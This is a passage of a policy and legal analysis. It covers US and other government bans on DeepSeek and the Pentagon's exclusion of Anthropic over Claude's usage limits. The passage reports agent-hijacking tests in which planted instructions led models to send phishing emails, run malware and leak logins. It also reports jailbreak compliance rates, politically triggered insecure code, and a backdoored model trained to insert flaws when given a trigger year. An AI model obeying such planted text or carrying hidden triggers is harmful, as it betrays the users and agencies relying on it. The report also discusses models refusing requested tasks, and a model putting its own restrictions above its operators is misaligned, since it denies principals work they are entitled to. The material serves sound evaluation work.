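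The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek immediately and to take its products off approved-product lists and out of the online marketplaces that agencies use. Agencies must also "immediately" remove products already in place or seek an exception, but the order sets no deadline for completing the removal. Until then, it only encourages precautions such as monitoring network traffic, logging activity and limiting what data can leave agency systems.

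**Reasons.** DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Users hand over personal information when they create an account, which may also let DeepSeek track their devices. Officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information, and DHS warns that this data could yield "actionable intelligence" on Americans or on government programmes, especially when combined with public data. The order also mentions possible malware in the models and critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the app by the security company NowSecure.

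Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception in writing. Each request needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and had to propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, decides on the requests.

If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. This matters more for suppliers than for agencies, which could have received the order directly. If a company whose product contained a DeepSeek model did not know about the order, it could not have warned its customers in time for them to apply. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not say how to count the 60 days. Counting from publication would extend the window to 19 December.

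DeepSeek's own deadline for going to court may also have passed. The deadline depends on when DHS notified the company, and was 22 September if that happened on the date of the order. China's foreign ministry objected to the order when it became public, but neither the notice nor TechCrunch's report on it included a statement from DeepSeek.

Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, linked the ban to American companies' complaints that Chinese rivals "distil" their models, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since at least late 2024. The order is dated more than six weeks before the advisory and does not cite it. Anger about distillation may have made officials keener to act,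 but the published reasons for the ban are about spying and insecure software.

### What does "developed using DeepSeek implementations" cover?

News reports paraphrase the order's clause on other companies' products differently. Bot Mutiny says it covers products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, which suggests that a DeepSeek model is part of the product. Woollacott says it covers any technology built with the aid of the company's models, which could include a payroll program with no AI in it if its programmers had used DeepSeek for help with the code.

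An agency does not need to rely on the disputed phrase to remove DeepSeek's app from an official's work phone, because the app is DeepSeek's own product. All of DHS's reasons apply to it, and the agency can comply by deleting the app and blocking the website.

Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release. An official whose agency runs such a copy on servers in Virginia has no account with DeepSeek, and the prompts do not go to China. DHS evidently knew about this arrangement, since it limits its complaint about accounts to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models.

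The agency would still have to stop using the copy, because the order applies whether the model is classed as a DeepSeek product or the cloud company's offering is classed as a third-party service developed with one. Of DHS's reasons, only the possibility of malware or other flaws in the model itself clearly applies here. The agency would probably just have to switch off that model, not leave the cloud company altogether. The cloud company could still sell R1 to private customers.

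**A product fine-tuned from the weights.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Another American firm could retrain R1 on legal documents and sell agencies a contract-review tool under its own name, without DeepSeek ever seeing the data. This is still the case that the phrase fits best, because the firm would have developed its tool from DeepSeek's weights. There is a security argument for covering such a tool, since a flaw hidden in the original weights could survive the retraining.

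The question is harder when the product contains none of DeepSeek's weights. For example, a developer might train its own model on text that R1 produced. A literal reading covers that model because the developer used DeepSeek's model to build it, even though it contains no DeepSeek files that could carry malware. The payroll program's connection to DeepSeek is weaker still.

The narrower reading seems more sensible. It covers only products that contain or run a DeepSeek model or one derived from its weights. This matches the Act, which applies to information technology, including technology embedded in other products. Agencies would also have a better chance of complying, because a supplier should know which model its product runs but may have no record of which chatbot suggested a line of code.

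According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the order's procurement ban covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while only the removal requirement mentions third-party products. This makes little difference in practice, because an agency that bought a covered third-party product would have to remove it at once.

### What could DeepSeek do to end the order?

FASCSA gives a supplier more chances to influence the outcome than the Australian direction does. DeepSeek could have argued against the recommendation, and the council could have told it which changes might be enough. DHS must also review the order by July 2027 and could rescind it then or earlier.

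DeepSeek could fix its iPhone app and let outside researchers examine its models for hidden flaws, but it would still be exposed to Chinese law, as in the Australian case. The order does not list any steps that would lead DHS to lift it.

The council may have set out such steps in its confidential notice to DeepSeek. If so, the notice could have given the company a reason to change, but it would not have helped other developers. Similarly, Acronis may know why the government excluded it, but its competitors have only a database entry. A government that wanted to use these orders to encourage better conduct across an industry would have to publish what a developer must do to avoid one.

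## What evidence do the DeepSeek bans rest on?

Governments have given four reasons for excluding DeepSeek: Chinese law, security flaws in its app and servers, its models' behavior, and the accusation that it copied American models. Researchers have documented the security flaws and the models' weak safeguards in some detail. The legal concern is harder to test because it is about what Chinese authorities could demand.

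An agency that runs its own copy of DeepSeek's model avoids Chinese law and the flaws in the app, but if the model is easy to trick, running it on other servers doesn't fix that.

### Chinese law

DeepSeek stores users' data in China, so the argument is about what the Chinese state can do with it. Three laws matter most:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Intelligence agencies may ask them for help.
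- The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when these are protecting national security or investigating crimes.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies need data for the same purposes. The agencies must first go through a strict approval procedure.

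None of these laws gives the state an ongoing connection to DeepSeek's servers, and the intelligence law requires agencies to respect people's rights. But these limits give users in Australia or South Korea little protection, because Chinese officials approve the requests, the company may have to keep them secret, and foreign users have no realistic way to challenge them.

The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* concludes from China's intelligence laws that using DeepSeek's models is "highly likely" to create security risks. This is a reasonable inference about what the state could do, but it isn't evidence that the state has done it. Still, the lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, since a secret request would probably leave no public trace.

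American law also lets the government compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications, so an Australian department that bans DeepSeek but allows ChatGPT is deciding which foreign government it trusts. A department with confidential documents is sensible to consider this, and it can act without proof of spying. This concern doesn't apply if the department runs the model on its own machines.

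### Flaws in the app, website and servers

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz looked through DeepSeek's public internet addresses and found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz said DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of being told about it, but others could have found it first.

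*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes the leak as containing over a million chat histories. That figure is probably too high, because chats were only part of the log. The paper's broader criticism of DeepSeek's data handling is fair, since leaving a database open to the internet is a basic mistake.

NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app and published its findings in February 2025. The app had disabled an Apple protection that stops apps from sending unencrypted data, and it sent some registration and device data without encryption. Anyone monitoring the network, such as on public wifi, could read or alter this data. When the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method with a key written into the app, so anyone who inspected the app's code could find the key.

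DeepSeek fixed several security flaws during the Korean privacy investigation, but it is unclear whether these included the ones NowSecure had found. Bot Mutiny reports that DHS still relied on a NowSecure analysis in its July 2026 order. If this was the February 2025 analysis, it was 17 months old, which is a long time for an app that its developer can update at will.

The China Mobile finding came from Feroot Security, a Canadian company that analyzed the code of DeepSeek's web login page in early 2025. It found heavily disguised code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that American regulators had barred from the US market in 2019. The Associated Press asked other experts to check, and they confirmed the code was there.

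None of them saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, though they could not rule it out for other users. The code could be innocent, because Chinese apps commonly confirm a user's number through a phone company at login. It is unclear whether DeepSeek removed the code.

These flaws are good reasons to keep the app off officials' phones, at least until someone confirms that DeepSeek has fixed them. Neither the flaws nor the concern about Chinese law applies to a copy of the model that an agency runs on its own servers, because that copy does not use DeepSeek's app or database.

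### How easily attackers can trick the models

The most thorough public tests of DeepSeek's models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI evaluation office within NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

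One set of tests measured agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or run programs. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read. An official might ask an agent to summarise their email, for instance, and a hijacked agent would follow instructions in one of the messages to send the official's passwords to a stranger.

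Evaluators test for this by giving the agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, planting the attacker's instructions in the task material, and counting how often the agent follows them. For earlier tests on an Anthropic model, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free set of such simulations from researchers at ETH Zurich. It includes a simulated bank and travel service.

Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

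CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

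TechRepublic adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because a hosted service can have extra filters around the model and the raw DeepSeek weights had none. DeepSeek says the filters on its own service make R1 considerably safer. But for an agency that wants to run its own copy, the raw weights are the right thing to test.

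Hijacking and jailbreaks also harm different people. A hijacked agent harms the office that uses it, so CAISI's hijacking result is a strong reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to official email. A jailbroken model mostly harms third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helps to plan. Removing DeepSeek from the Treasury does little to protect them, because the attacker can still download the model.

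The published hijacking and jailbreak rates are for models from 2025. CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, in spring 2026, covered the newer V4 Pro but measured only its capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released another model in October 2026, a couple of days before news of the DHS order broke.

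Tests of other Chinese models suggest that weak defences are avoidable but not unique to DeepSeek. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The model withstood more rounds of specially designed attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. However, it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

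GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI set it to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting such work either. The DHS order names neither developer. If weak safeguards had been the reason for the order, it would probably cover other developers with the same problem.

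### Censorship and insecure code

DeepSeek's models avoid or slant answers on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In CAISI's tests, the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the security company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek with 1,156 questions on such subjects in January 2025 and found the censorship even in the open model.

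Running DeepSeek's model locally probably removes only some of its censorship. A local copy lacks the website's extra filter, which can erase an answer while the user is reading it, but tests on the raw weights found that DeepSeek had also trained some of the censorship into the model. Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February 2025, before those tests, thought that the censorship seemed to vanish when people ran the model locally.

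The most detailed of these tests is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked R1 to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the model refused in 45% of cases. R1 often wrote a full plan for the task in its visible reasoning, then gave a short refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without external filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

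CrowdStrike mainly wanted to know whether politically sensitive words made R1's code less secure. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan, and sent each prompt five times. Another language model then graded the code for security. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

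R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 gave 250 answers for each description, so the difference is about 20 answers, and a gap of that size could arise by chance among 121 descriptions. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

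In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. R1's website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

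CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. Its hypothesis is that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. The practical risk is the same either way, and it applies to any copy of R1. It also applies to a smaller model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers, and that model often showed the effect more strongly.

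### The accusation of copying

The most detailed official account of how DeepSeek allegedly distilled American models is the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It describes companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams and hiding behind middlemen called "transfer stations" to get around American developers' ban on users in China.

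The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Some of these dates can't be right, because the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek could have used those two models for later versions of V3, but not for the version of R1 that came out in January 2025 and prompted the first bans. The advisory doesn't include the account records an outsider would need to check the rest.

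Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, roughly 1%, to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations.

DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. In a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said the web pages it had collected for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned from them indirectly.

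The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of acquiring data by distillation. Even apart from distillation, the figure does not cover the full cost of developing the model, since it excludes earlier research and trial runs (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

Copying harms American developers, but it doesn't make the resulting model dangerous to an agency that uses it. If copying is a reason for a ban, it applies equally to DeepSeek's app and to the same model running on an American server. This may help explain why some American officials want to exclude the open weights as well.

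One argument connects copying with safety. Anthropic says that models built by copying others are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), though he meant safeguards that keep a model politically neutral. DeepSeek's high jailbreak rate fits Anthropic's argument but does not prove it, because a developer that did little safety training would get the same result without copying anyone.

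### The dispute over open weights

Hartford, who develops open models with their refusals removed, sharply criticizes the American evidence in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford accepts that sending data to DeepSeek's servers is risky, but accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using those servers and running a copy of the model elsewhere. NIST's evaluation contained no evidence of spyware or a backdoor in the weights. Hartford says that anyone who runs the weights locally and monitors the network will see that they send nothing out.

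Hartford also argues that the weak safeguards reflect a small safety budget, and that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, which tend to have fewer protections. The second criticism is partly wrong, because CAISI's four American models included one open model, gpt-oss, though a single model is a weak basis for comparison. When Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts in January 2025, it blocked none. Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%.

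CAISI used some private benchmarks, which Hartford calls advocacy because outsiders cannot repeat them. Keeping some tests private makes sense, though, because developers can't train their models on the questions. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind.

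The charge of political bias has some basis. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

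Hartford's network test can show that a model does not send data to China, but not that the model behaves well. The usual file format for weights holds only numbers, so it is unlikely to contain ordinary malware, and an agency can inspect the code that comes with the file. Harmful behaviour hidden in the weights is much harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

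Nobody has shown that DeepSeek did anything like this. The published evidence supports keeping DeepSeek's models away from official email and sensitive code, but it is weaker support for banning a local copy used for tasks like translating public documents.

A complete ban is still easier to enforce than a list of permitted uses. Agencies also lose little under a ban, because they can run open-weight models from American developers instead. Taboga notes that those developers released some of these models partly in response to R1.

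### Does any ban cite a safety pledge?

None of the bans described so far cites a missing, weak or broken safety pledge. Virginia's order comes closest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order mentions, besides Chinese access to data, studies that found DeepSeek vulnerable to jailbreaks and unable to block harmful prompts. But the governor did not ask DeepSeek to promise better safeguards or offer to lift the ban if it did.

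Outside government, *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to the subject of safety pledges by contrasting DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have let the American and British AI safety institutes test their models. It says DeepSeek sacrificed security for the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. Test results can show that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but they can't establish the reason.

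DeepSeek had made a safety pledge before any of the bans. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a government-backed industry alliance had organised. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data, and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

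These promises resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but are vaguer. Companies from several countries made those commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks setting the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the commitments, but DeepSeek did not.

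By the end of 2025 DeepSeek had not published a safety framework of this kind, and it is unclear whether it has since. It did include safety tests in its *Nature* paper, published eight months after R1's release. DeepSeek rated R1 without filters as about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that others could weaken the model's safeguards by retraining it.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek has kept its pledge. The open database seems inconsistent with a promise to protect data. But the pledge set no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so even a 94% failure rate does not clearly break it. A government that wanted to punish a breach would need a more precise promise. DeepSeek signed about five weeks before the first bans, and none of the governments that banned it credited it for signing or accused it of breaking the pledge.

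## Can a developer be excluded because of its own safety limits?

A US appeals court has ruled that the Pentagon can exclude a developer because of the developer's own safety limits. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had found a parallel measure unlawful, mainly because the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public. The two courts applied different laws, and Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

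### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company received clearance to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

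The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers with looser terms than the public version. Its terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick out a target, decide it met the criteria for attack, and fire.

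Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon a separate reason for each limit. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

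The clause would not have authorised anything illegal. But American law does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and Anthropic thought the law on surveillance was out of date. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

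Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The exclusion

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban on commercial dealings would have stopped a caterer on an army base from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

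Civilian agencies moved quickly. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and DHS told staff to block Anthropic's tools. Five months later, DHS ordered the removal of DeepSeek.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

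Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeal court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), gives 6 March.

Judge Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the "supply chain risk" label to a domestic company.

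### What rival developers agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

That deal apparently included some safeguards, because Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. But OpenAI did not claim a say over military operations. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees that they might think one American strike was good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

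Altman's remark is compatible with OpenAI ruling out certain uses in advance. Anthropic also said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. The clearer difference between the companies is that OpenAI reached terms the Pentagon would accept. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, nevertheless filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic.

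### Two laws, two definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, applies only to the Pentagon's national security systems, and Congress passed it out of concern about attacks on military networks. The second was FASCSA. Hegseth used Section 4713 of the Act, which lets the head of an agency act alone to protect that agency's own purchasing. The DeepSeek order later came from a different FASCSA procedure, in which a council investigates and makes recommendations.

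Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | The same first two, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
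| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" a product or its data |
| Which court hears a challenge | Federal district court, here in California | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA exclusion, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both suits on 9 March.

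The early rulings differed. On 26 March Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war.

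### The California ruling

Lin's August order rejected the section 3252 designation on almost every ground that Anthropic raised.

Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and hacking. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, does neither, and it does not become an adversary of the United States by insisting.

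The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaves, during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that to change the model it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a second declaration a week later mentioned only the risk from future versions.

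The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote this one while he was still negotiating the contract. Nothing in the file discussed a less intrusive measure.

Lin also found two constitutional violations. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and it had damaged the company's reputation and barred it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. On the second point, she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

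Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her order stops the government from using this label and these directives but does not require anyone to buy Claude.

The section 3252 designation was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department conceded in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon and, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The broadest reading of the DeepSeek order, by contrast, would cover software written with DeepSeek's help.

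### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasised different facts from those that had persuaded Lin. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it performing certain tasks, and these had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

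The legal question was whether this counts as a risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people who mean harm. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy, and what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

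On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is controlling the product's design to deny the customer some of its functions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded from the law's wording and legislative history that it targets "nefarious actors" who commit deliberately subversive acts through deception. She also pointed out that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers too strict is certain to "manipulate" the product, rather than merely at risk of doing so.

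The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others need no malice, and FASCSA refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary". But "sabotage" already implies hostility, and lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "or otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific items before it.

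Henderson's reading seems stronger, partly because many ordinary products would meet the majority's definition, including a program that locks itself when its licence expires. An agency would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security, but courts tend to defer to the Pentagon on that question.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. FASCSA normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency head can delay the notice if national security requires immediate action.

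### Was it the refusal or the criticism?

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin held that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without that criticism.

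Michael's memo contains material for both conclusions. It gives four reasons why the risk had grown:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It wanted a role in approving operations.
- It was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

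Only the third reason is plainly about speech. Hegseth's ultimatum also supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused and tied it to the contract term. The government added that Amodei had been calling for AI safety for years without being penalized.

Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and raised no security concern. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported on the dispute. When Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion, they attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance".

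Both motives probably contributed. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Trump ordered agencies with no military role to stop using Claude. Lin had to judge that wider campaign, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's FASCSA exclusion.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedents and with Lin's decision.

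The FASCSA exclusion stands until the full court acts on the petition, which was still pending on 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### The Pentagon's argument

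A buyer may refuse a supplier that can change a product the buyer depends on. This is especially reasonable with AI because nobody can read a model's weights and predict everything it will do, whereas an army can take a rifle apart to see how it works. The supplier also trains each new version, so the buyer has to rely on the supplier's intentions.

Anthropic's intentions are part of its product because it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A model with that training might resist a lawful surveillance task even if the contract allowed it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes government lawyer Eric Hamilton, who said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond raising objections and manipulate the software.

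The Pentagon also had practical reasons for concern. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call. A model that fails during a battle puts soldiers in the same danger whether the cause is sabotage or the developer's principles.

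Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have been enough, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no control over Anthropic. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, reads the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

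### The reply

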